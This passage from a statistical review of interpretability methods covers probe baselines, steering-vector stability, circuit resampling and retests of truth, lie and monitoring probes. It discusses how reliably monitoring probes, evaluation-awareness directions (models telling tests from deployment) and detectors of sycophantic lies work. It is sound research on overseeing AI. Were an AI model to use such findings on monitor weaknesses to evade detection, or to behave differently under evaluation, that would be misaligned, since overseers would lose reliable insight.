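1. Set aside half of the reference items.
2. Split them into two groups that differ on a chosen surface feature.
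3. Adjust the split until the groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference items are.
4. Fit probes that separate the two groups at every layer, and compute the same depth contrast.
5. Subtract this baseline contrast from the real one.

The items in both groups are supposed to be absent from the training data, so memorization can't explain the baseline contrast. The correction reduced the false-positive rate from 0.72 to 0.05. When the baseline used half as many items as the main comparison, the rate was 0.22, compared with 0.07 at equal sizes. Braun therefore requires twice as many reference items as suspect items.

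### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

An alternative to shuffling labels is to bootstrap the items while keeping the fitted probe fixed. In Braun's simulations, this gave false-positive rates of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.02 to 0.025 for a permutation test that refitted the probe to each set of shuffled labels. Braun reports 40 to 60 simulated runs per setting, so a rate of 0.09 is only about four or five false positives, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

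The gap arises because a different sample of prompts would have produced a different probe, and a bootstrap with a fixed probe leaves out that variation. The fixed-probe bootstrap is appropriate for a company that has already built a probe and wants to know how well it will work on new requests. A claim about what the model represents also has to account for how the probe would vary with the sample of prompts.

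### The baseline was an estimate too

Braun then tried the corrected method on real models. On WikiMIA, the text-only probe reached an accuracy of about 0.86, so Braun drew no conclusion about contamination. The baseline groups there contained only unseen articles, yet the probes' accuracy at separating them varied by 13 to 29 percentage points across layers, so some correction for depth is necessary.

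Four further comparisons used training and held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The text-only probe performed near chance, and Braun found no sign of memory. But if there is no effect, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and these were all between 0.94 and 1.00. The correction may have subtracted too much, because groups chosen to differ on a surface feature will usually be somewhat separable even when the real sets are not.

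The best test used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random subset of questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to the training data, with either 7 or 50 copies of each. Random assignment made the seen and withheld questions exchangeable. Braun tested both models with the full text of each record and with the question alone.

| Copies of each question | Text given to the model | p-value with the baseline held fixed | Baseline's standard deviation relative to the null's | p-value including the baseline's variance |
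| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |

The p-value of 0.0075 was suspicious for three reasons. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, but the result for fifty was not significant. With the question alone, the seven-copy model gave a contrast in the opposite direction. The seven-copy result was also not significant before the correction. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would not have caught the problem, since it only raises the p-value to 0.03.

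The cause was the partly random split of the reference items used to form the baseline. A different split gives a different baseline contrast and so a different corrected result. The permutation test shuffled the labels and refitted the main probe each time, but it kept the same baseline throughout. Its null distribution therefore included chance variation in the main contrast but not in the baseline contrast subtracted from it.

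Braun redrew the split eight times for each of the four tests. The baseline contrast's standard deviation across these splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times the null distribution's. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. For the result with p = 0.0075, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65 times the null's. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a contrast about 2.43 null standard deviations above zero, or 1.48 total standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Braun made the same adjustment by adding a random error with the baseline's standard deviation to every shuffled contrast, and got 0.0745.

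By the same calculation, a test that holds the baseline fixed and has a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of 16% to 19%. If four such tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 50%.

The adjusted p-value of 0.0745 is rough. It relies on a standard deviation estimated from only eight draws, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.20. The eight draws also split the same reference items, so they don't measure how much the baseline would change with new items. Braun treats results this close to the threshold as unresolved. Averaging the baseline over many splits would reduce the part of the error that comes from the random draw.

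The simulations had missed the problem because their surface feature closely tracked the real differences between items. With real text, a researcher has to guess which feature matters, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. When Braun made the simulated feature less informative, the baseline's standard deviation rose about twentyfold. This result is hard to reconcile with an earlier simulation in the study, which had suggested that a poor feature reduces power without adding false positives.

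### Requiring a signal at several adjacent layers

Some researchers guard against chance peaks by accepting a signal only if it appears at several layers in a row. This would be very strict if layers varied independently. With a 5% false-positive rate at each of 48 layers, the chance of three false positives in a row anywhere would be about 0.5%.

Neighbouring layers don't vary independently, because each layer only adds an update to the activation it receives. If a quirk of the prompts happens to match the labels at layer 10, most of it is still there at layers 11 and 12, so the three high scores largely reflect the same coincidence.

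Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured the effect in their study of a protein model with 48 layers. They refitted the probes on 100 shuffles of the labels within each protein, which gave 100 null curves of score against depth. They set the threshold at each layer to the 96th-lowest of the 100 null scores. To find a rule's error rate, they compared each null curve with thresholds computed from the other 99, because a curve would otherwise help to raise the threshold it had to pass. The table compares their results in four groups of proteins with the results expected if the layers were independent.

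| Adjacent layers required | Measured false-positive rate | Rate if layers were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | about 0.001% |

Correlation between layers lowers the error rate of the one-layer rule, because there are fewer separate chances for a false positive. It raises the error rate of rules that require a longer run of layers, because a false positive at one layer makes false positives at others more likely. With only 100 null curves, the five-layer rule's error rates have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

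Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had chosen five layers in advance, based on the simulation in which the three-layer rule placed a weak signal from layer 20 at layer 1. The bootstrap interval for that estimate ran from layer 0 to layer 22, but a reader who saw only the estimate would not have known how uncertain it was. The five-layer rule gave the correct layer, but its interval was just as wide.

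The required number of layers depends on how far chance variation carries from one layer to the next, so five is not safe for every model. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, found the same kind of dependence in simulated recordings of brain activity, where smoothing made nearby time points similar. Requiring a run half as long as the smoothing window still gave too many false positives, while requiring a run as long as the whole window lowered the rate to the intended level or below.

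Even a well-calibrated rule may not find the layer where a signal begins, because a weak signal passes the threshold later than a strong one that starts at the same layer. Some neuroscientists instead calculate one p-value for a whole run of high scores. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, warns that this does not control errors at individual time points, so the start and end of the run remain uncertain. In the protein model, the signal passed the threshold at all 48 layers in every group, so its starting layer could not distinguish the groups.

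### Steps outside the shuffle

A permutation test accounts only for the steps that the researcher repeats in every shuffle. In a small study, omitting one step can change the conclusion. Suppose a probe on a model's activations classifies 16 of 20 test statements correctly (0.80), and a control probe on the word embeddings classifies 13 correctly (0.65). If the researcher treats 0.65 as exact, the difference has a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. If the researcher includes the control's error and assumes the two errors are independent, the p-value is about 0.14. The errors are probably not independent, because some statements are hard for both probes, and accounting for this would lower the second p-value somewhat.

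Refitting both probes in every shuffle and recording the difference would account for the noise in both scores. It would not remove a bias like the one from Braun's large sets of surface features, because that bias disappears when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling also doesn't change anything that is independent of the labels, such as a random choice of control prompts, so the researcher has to redraw those choices separately and add the resulting variation to the null distribution.

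## How much steering vectors and circuits change when the prompts are redrawn

A probe's direction depends on the sample of prompts, as the baseline did in the contamination study. A high AUROC doesn't show how much the direction would change with different prompts, because it describes only the direction from one sample. Such changes matter most when researchers use the direction itself, for instance to compare it with other directions or as a steering vector, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

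### Noise in an averaged direction

Suppose each contrast pair gives a difference vector equal to a true direction μ plus noise with covariance matrix Σ. If the pairs are independent, the noise in the average of *n* difference vectors has covariance Σ/*n*, and its expected squared length is the total variance, tr(Σ), divided by *n*. The typical length of the noise therefore falls as 1/√*n*, so halving that length takes four times as many pairs.

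In high dimensions, small errors on each axis add up. Suppose μ has length 1 and the noise in a single pair has a standard deviation of only 0.1 on each of 4,096 axes. The total variance is about 41, so the noise in one pair typically has length 6.4. Averaging five pairs reduces this to 2.9, almost three times the length of μ.

Noise spread over that many axes is nearly perpendicular to μ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is then about

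1/√(1 + *r*/*n*), where *r* = tr(Σ)/|μ|².

| Typical length of a single difference, relative to μ | *r* | Cosine with 5 pairs | 50 pairs | 500 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 6.5 | 41 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The last row is the example above. The first two use ratios from Llama 2-7B-Chat. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) found that a single difference was about twice as long as the average vector on the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. The formula is less accurate if the pairs are related or if most of the noise lies along a few axes.

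### How quickly steering vectors settle

Braun also measured convergence directly on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13 and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The vectors converged with fewer pairs on datasets where steering worked better, as the formula predicts if those datasets have a smaller *r*.

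The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the cosines for the larger subsets. At 500 pairs, the cosine would be exactly 1 by construction. With an *r* of 15, the formula implies a cosine of 0.97 between a 150-pair vector and a reference that includes those pairs, but 0.94 if the reference comes from 500 new pairs. The overlap therefore reduces the apparent disagreement by almost half at 150 pairs, but makes little difference at 15 pairs (0.72 against 0.70).

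*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) bootstrapped its data 200 times and treated a direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.80. Directions in layers 6 to 15 passed, while those in layers 0 to 5 mostly fell between 0.74 and 0.80. Layer 0 had the greatest separation between moral categories, so the paper advises caution about that layer's exact geometry.

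The threshold of 0.80 is low. Even if a difference of means were pure noise, its bootstrap resamples would have a cosine of about 0.71 with it, because they reuse the same items and therefore share the same noise. By the same calculation, a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.66 with the true direction. These figures are approximate for other kinds of probe, but a bootstrap cosine of 0.74 is weak evidence of a stable direction.

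### New questions or new templates

How much a direction changes also depends on what the researcher redraws. Noël's evaluation-awareness direction changed little with new items but a lot with new framing text. Braun found something similar with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the reference on most datasets, probably because every pair contained the same instruction. But cosines between vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

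Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much the instructions and the questions each contribute to variation in steering vectors. They built vectors for 20 concepts in three models by combining five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions. Each combination of an instruction pair and a question gave one difference vector. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in the direction of these vectors, and the instructions for 16%. The other 42% depended on the particular combination of the two.

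Those shares describe single differences. The final vector averages over 100 questions but only five pairs of instructions, so averaging removes much more of the variation due to questions. If the five pairs are typical of what someone might write, the choice of instructions accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the vector. Writing ten more pairs of instructions would stabilise the vector more than adding a thousand questions.

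A vector can change direction without changing its effect much. When Robertson and colleagues dropped the least consistent pair of instructions for eight concepts, the steering score fell by an average of only 0.7 points out of 100. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for one behaviour from several question sets. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one set aligned with none of the others but still worked on another set's questions. It came from a different layer (layer 3) than the others, which may explain part of the low cosine. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but no effect on behaviour.

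Researchers who care about behaviour should therefore measure how much the steering effect varies as well. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) benchmark 23 methods. Their measures include the share of the full effect that a method achieves with less data and how much the effect varies between training subsets of the same size. The methods differed sharply in how much data they needed. As a control, they compute a difference of means after dividing the examples at random, which is the steering equivalent of shuffling labels.

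### Concept activation vectors

Directions fitted by a classifier also become more stable with more data. An early example is the concept activation vector, introduced in 2018 mainly for image models. To find a vector for stripes, a researcher collects striped images and random images, trains a linear classifier to tell apart the model's activations on the two sets, and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.

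Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a concept activation vector changes when the random examples are redrawn. Their main theorem covers vectors fitted by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, as the number of random examples, *N*, grows and the concept examples stay fixed. If β_*N* is the fitted vector and β_∞ its limit, then √*N*(β_*N* − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The variance of the vector therefore falls as 1/*N*. The theorem assumes that this limit exists and that the random examples lie on every side of the concept's average activation, among other conditions. In experiments with images, tables and text, the variance fell at roughly this rate as *N* rose from 10 to 300.

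For a difference of means, the variance due to the random examples is exactly tr(Σ)/*N*, where Σ is now their covariance. The concept examples are also a sample, and redrawing *n* of them adds their total variance divided by *n*. Concepts in one widely used image collection have about 50 examples on average. With 50 concept images and equal variance in both classes, going from 50 random images to an unlimited number only halves the vector's total variance. The vector then converges to a limit that depends on those particular 50 concept images. The same limitation applies to probes for rare behaviours.

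Researchers often summarise a concept activation vector with a score called TCAV. For the concept "stripes" and the class "zebra", TCAV is the share of zebra images for which moving the activation along the stripe vector raises the model's zebra score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of TCAV stopped falling even though the vector kept getting more stable. TCAV depends only on the sign of each image's response. If the response is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign, and if the limiting response is exactly zero, the sign remains unstable however much data is used.

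Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using one large sample to get a stable vector, and averaging over several smaller samples to get a stable TCAV score. The variance of the average falls as 1/*s* with *s* independent samples. However, an image with no real response will still count as positive about half the time, so researchers should also report how many responses are close to zero.

### Stable vectors that steer the wrong way

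More prompt pairs bring a steering vector closer to the average difference, but the average may not suit every prompt. Suppose adding a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on two-thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. A larger test will confirm the average gain of 1, but the vector still lowers the score on a third of the prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, reported that on a dataset about support for gun rights, the average moved smoothly towards the target answer as the steering strength increased, but a significant fraction of examples moved away from it. Earlier studies had reported only the average.

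Braun's larger study found the same problem. Across the 36 datasets, steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. No prompt type was clearly best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with the others. But the prompt type strongly affected which questions steering pushed away from the target answer. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were even negatively correlated.

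*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Raising the strength to 8 shifted the model's preference almost every time, but the text often became incoherent or strayed from the topic.

One possible explanation is that the estimated direction is wrong. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the average difference by the total variance within the two classes, which is close to the inverse of *r*. Across 38 datasets and various layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the strength of the steering effect in each of six models. In simulated activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

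Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause in Braun's data, though. Braun trained each vector on 250 pairs, which gives an expected cosine of about 0.97 even if *r* is 15. A low signal-to-noise ratio can also mean that the pairs share no direction, in which case adding pairs only makes the average more precise. Braun favours this explanation, and it fits the large question effect that Robertson and colleagues measured.

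Robertson and colleagues argue that many steering failures come from using the wrong layer or strength. Braun used the same layer for every dataset, so choosing a layer for each dataset might have reduced the number of questions steered the wrong way. But Robertson and colleagues' search brings back selection bias, because they report each run's best score from 50 trials of layer and strength.

### Circuits under resampling

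Some interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small set of a model's connections that carries out a task. To score a connection, they replace the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tests how stable such circuits are. All three researchers also worked on the dead-salmon experiments on BERT. The paper studies gpt2-small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on a standard task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the library, Tom handed a book to" with the other name, "Anna".

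The overlap between two circuits was measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 16, their index is 16/24, or about 0.67.

| What changed | Average overlap, gpt2-small on this task | Average over all models and tasks tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap resample of the prompts | 0.67 | 0.56 |
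| New prompts from the same generator | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections are sensitive to sampling noise but that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The comparison may not support this. With datasets of equal size, new prompts from a generator should vary about as much as bootstrap resamples, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.88 probably comes from another difference between the datasets, such as their size. High overlap can also be trivial, as on subject-verb agreement, where gpt2-small's circuits always matched perfectly but the circuit had only one connection with the default settings.

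Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. On the name task, the overlap with a typical 20-connection circuit ranged from 1.00 to 0.04, depending mainly on how the researchers approximated the scores. The lowest overlap came from a method that found a five-connection circuit, which shared only one connection with the typical circuit. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on about the same share of prompts (10% and 11%), so prediction error gives no reason to prefer either one.

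The scores behind the circuits also varied between prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's score was about half its mean when computed exactly, and often larger than the mean with a common fast approximation. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but because the cutoff either keeps or drops each connection, a small remaining error can change which connections are in the circuit. The TCAV score is similarly sensitive to responses near zero. Two connections with nearly equal scores can replace each other in the circuit from one resample to the next, and the Jaccard index counts each swap in full, however unimportant the connections are.

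Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting each circuit along with its average overlap across bootstrap resamples. They also note that a circuit may have a stable core that this measure misses. Listing how often each connection appears across the resamples would help identify that core and take no extra computation.

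## Probe results retested on larger prompt sets

No study seems to have estimated how often a separation found by a probe on a dozen prompts holds on a larger set, for example by repeating a sample of small probing results with more prompts. There are only individual retests, and they differ in what they change from the original experiment.

Some retests use more prompts of the same kind, which shows whether the original score was luck. Others use new templates or topics, which shows whether the probe detects the intended property or something else that the original prompts had in common. A few use a new model. A single retest can combine these changes. For example, Vicidomini's truth axis scored lower on 250 pairs than on 45, but the larger set also contained less familiar facts.

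### More prompts of the same kind

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how monitoring probes improve with more training examples. Each probe was trained to detect either high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on 14 separate collections totaling 6,462 conversations. Checkervarty then fitted a curve to each series of scores to estimate how many training conversations gave half of the total improvement.

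Half the improvement took a median of 22 conversations for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. When the training and test conversations were all of one kind, such as unjustified refusals, it took only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the other kinds. Its AUROC on those was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With real conversations instead of generated ones, these scores were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

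A probe fitted on a few dozen prompts may therefore gain a lot from new kinds of prompts but little from more of the same kind. This applies only to the fit set. Checkervarty's test sets were large, so the result doesn't justify trusting a score from ten test prompts.

### A digit that larger training sets barely revealed

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested whether a small study had found nothing because it had too little data, in a case where other evidence showed that the information was present. Merin gave language models arithmetic word problems and tried to read one digit of the question from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

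Merin took 77 questions and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. An ordinary probe, which uses each prompt by itself, was right at most 14% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and reached 23% in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times in a loop. Merin then subtracted the average activation of the ten copies from each copy, which left only differences caused by the digit, and fitted the same type of probe to what remained. On held-out questions, this minimal-pair probe averaged 88% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored 92% to 97% in Ouro-1.4B.

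Perhaps 77 questions were too few for the ordinary probe. In preregistered follow-ups, Merin fitted it on up to 5,249 different questions and tested it on 1,000 more. For two larger models, Merin added 40,000 questions from another collection.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe on the new test questions | Ordinary probe, 77 questions | Ordinary probe, 5,249 questions | Ordinary probe, 45,249 questions |
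| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.19 | not run |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.36 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The table gives the ordinary probe's accuracy at its best layer or loop. Merin chose that layer or loop using the test questions, so selection bias could only have raised the ordinary probe's accuracy and narrowed the gap.

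The digit was present in Qwen2.5-1.5B despite the probe's 14% score. The small sample was only a minor reason for the low score, since 68 times as many questions raised it only to 19%. The main obstacle was that the digit's effect is small. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten copies of a question varied only 5% to 7% as much as different questions did, and the questions varied along the same directions as the digit. More questions help a probe estimate those directions but don't reduce the variation between questions, which can be removed by comparing copies of one question.

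In Ouro-1.4B, the last doubling of the training questions added 0.060 to the ordinary probe's score, enough to count as still climbing under Merin's preregistered rule. Even at that rate, the probe would need ten more doublings, or over five million questions, to catch up with the minimal-pair probe. In the two larger models, the last doubling added less than 0.01 on questions from the original collection but 0.014 and 0.018 on questions from the added collection. Merin therefore does not rule out that more data could help.

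Merin had also set criteria in advance for a replication in other models, including an average of at least 0.80 for the minimal-pair probe in the 77-question experiment. Both Qwen models met the criteria. Ouro-2.6B averaged 0.79, and Merin reported that result as mixed.

The minimal-pair probe needs all ten copies of a question, so it can't read the digit from a single new prompt. The lower scores are the relevant ones for a monitor that receives each request once. A high score from a minimal-pair probe doesn't show that the model computed anything. When Merin varied a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, the probe identified the word at least 99% of the time in Ouro-1.4B.

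### A probe that failed its preregistered test

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain the option it is about to reject. Each puzzle described a network of named states with two opening moves, A and B, and Gemma-4-31B-it had to answer with the better move. A probe used the activation just before the answer to predict which of six named states came second on the path the model had not chosen. The main test used pairs of related puzzles with different unchosen paths, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both puzzles. Independent guesses would get 2.8% of pairs correct.

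Sion fixed the criteria before the test. The test would count only if it had at least 180 usable pairs from at least 100 families, where a family is a set of variants of one puzzle. The probe also had to beat four baselines, one of which used only simple features of the text and the model's answer. Sion chose the layer and other settings using separate puzzles and scored the test set once.

The test set yielded 293 usable pairs from 200 families. The probe was right on both puzzles in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for the text baseline. The probe failed because it beat only one of the four baselines.

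The 95% interval ran from 0.7% to 3.8%, so the test set was large enough to show that this probe did not work. But the sample-size criteria covered only the test set and did not test whether the probe was capable of finding the information. Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. It compared the activation with a fixed embedding of each name, which poorly matched how the model represents the names in context.

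Replacing these embeddings with activations from the positions where the model processes each name raised paired accuracy to 69% on development data. This result was also ambiguous, because each puzzle had only two states at the relevant depth, so a probe that found the chosen state could infer the other by elimination. A control that used this elimination strategy scored 82%.

Sion then designed pairs of puzzles in which the answer can't be found by elimination. The unchosen path forks into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two swap roles between the paired puzzles, while the names and the best move stay the same. The probe has to identify which continuation leads to the reward, and chance accuracy is 50%. As a positive control, Sion counted a failure only if the same type of probe could identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve names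 at least 80% of the time.

In the first run, the positive control reached only 40%, so Sion treated the probe's 48% on the unchosen path as inconclusive. Part of the problem was that Sion had chosen layer 56 from scores close to chance; at layer 40, the positive control reached 75%. The control also improved with more data, from 39% with about 218 training puzzles to 62% with 421 and 75% with 852. Sion then added more families and used the positive control to choose the layer, on puzzles kept separate from the evaluation.

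The positive control now reached 89%, but the probe's accuracy on the unchosen path was still 52.1% (p = 0.18). This failure is more informative than the original one because the same kind of probe succeeded at a related task. The 95% interval of 48.0% to 55.7% makes a strong signal unlikely for this type of probe but doesn't rule out a weak one.

Sion estimated that a further test with 600 families would have about 35% power if the true accuracy were 52%, and decided not to run it. By the same calculation, 80% power would require about 1,900 families. Recording the activations for 4,800 puzzles had cost less than a dollar, so money was hardly an obstacle, but an accuracy of 52% would have been hard to interpret.

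Sion also corrected the null hypothesis before the new runs. The original plan counted pairs with both answers right and compared the rate with 25%. But the correct answer flips within each pair, so a probe that always gives opposite answers gets both right or both wrong, and by chance it gets both right in half the pairs. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule produced a false positive every time. Sion switched to accuracy on single puzzles and a permutation test that flips the sign of whole families' results, which lowered the false-positive rate to about 2%.

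### Truth probes on new topics

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an informal study from 2024, comes closest to measuring what share of probes hold up when retested. It fitted about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of 8 fitting methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers, and tested each on every dataset. It scored them by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by that of the best probe trained directly on that dataset. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, averaged 92.8%.

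A recovery of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing already recovers 56% when the best direct probe on a two-choice dataset is 90% accurate. In that case, an 80% recovery means an accuracy of 72%, and the gain over guessing is just over half of the direct probe's. The 36% covers every combination of settings, including many that nobody would have reported, and the usual fit set had 400 questions rather than a dozen, so the figure doesn't measure how often published findings hold up.

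*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks and that most pairs of probe directions have a cosine below 0.5. The paper loosely calls these pairs near-orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 is much more closely aligned than a random pair.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying, one that inverts the usual expectations, scored only about 0.28 on the five types. Training on all the data together gave high scores on every kind of data. *Generalizable Probes for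 Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that training on diverse datasets improves transfer. It cites other studies that found truth probes sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors.

A score well below 0.5 usually means the probe relied on a feature whose relation to the label has reversed. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), earlier probes had picked up negation, the probability of the text, deception-related scenarios and writing style. Testing on more prompts of the original kind would not have revealed any of these.

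Whether a probe works on new kinds of statements can depend on the layer it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and got nearly perfect scores from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on the negated statements too. Testing every layer on more statements of the original kind could not have revealed this difference.

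Whether a probe result survives retesting also depends on the criterion for success. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested transfer to negated statements and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which half of all meaningless directions would achieve. Yen used a much stricter criterion for the knowledge-conflict probe, and it ruled out a claim even though the best score was 0.98.

A lower score on new data can also mean that the data contain less information. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compares each probe score with a floor, the best prediction from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input. In one experiment, small models learned to combine the results of several studies. When Garg changed the type of data, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to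 0.09. The probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%, so the representation had not got worse.

Garg also rechecked four influential claims about what language models represent: the locations of places, positions in the board game Othello, whether a statement is true, and a user's demographic groups. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

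### How many framings a comparison needs

Noël found that an evaluation-awareness direction barely changes with new items but changes a lot with new framing text. Of the variance in the directions, 27% was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing.

Researchers have used such directions to compare models, so Noël calculated how reliable the comparison would be with more framings or more items. The method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological testing. It splits the variance of the scores into a part due to real differences between models, *M*, and parts due to models responding differently to different framings, *F*, or to different blocks of items, *I*. With *k* framings, *n* blocks of items and leftover variance *E*, the reliability of the comparison is

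*M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *E*/(*kn*)).

A reliability of 1 means that the scores differ only because the models differ. With one framing and one block of items, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, because *F* was 13.4 times as large as *I* and adding items does not reduce *F*. An unlimited number of framings, with the same items, would raise reliability to 0.541.

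Noël estimates that reaching a conventional reliability of 0.80 would take about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. Most studies use only one. The estimate for a second family of models was similar, at ten. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only four models. Given the differences Noël measured in the main family, reliability would not reach 0.80 with any number of framings unless more items were added.

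The test set also compares multiple-choice questions with ordinary user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the format, and adding more items from the same source would not fix this.

### A new model

Checkervarty's ranking of the three concepts held up fairly well in three other models, although instruction following could not be learned in the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. Claims about a mechanism or its location may generalize less well to other models.

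*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested evidence that a model writing poetry settles on a rhyme at the line break, before writing the line. The retest reproduced the shape of the original curve in open models, but no probe found the planned word at the line break. The original study had not reported its steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the retest had to reconstruct them.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine versions of each of four model sizes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that attend mainly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps across these versions, but their positions in the model were much less consistent. If probes behave similarly, a finding that a model represents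 truth may carry over to another model even if the claim that it does so in layer 17 does not.

### The prompts a result is about

Trott argues that generalising from a sample requires stating the population, and that interpretability researchers rarely say which models their sample represents. Trott adds in a footnote that the same problem applies to prompts. Twenty statements about cities might represent all sentences of the form "Lyon is a city in France", all simple facts, or all true and false statements. A confidence interval computed from those twenty statements applies only to the first population, and only if the researcher chose a representative set of cities.

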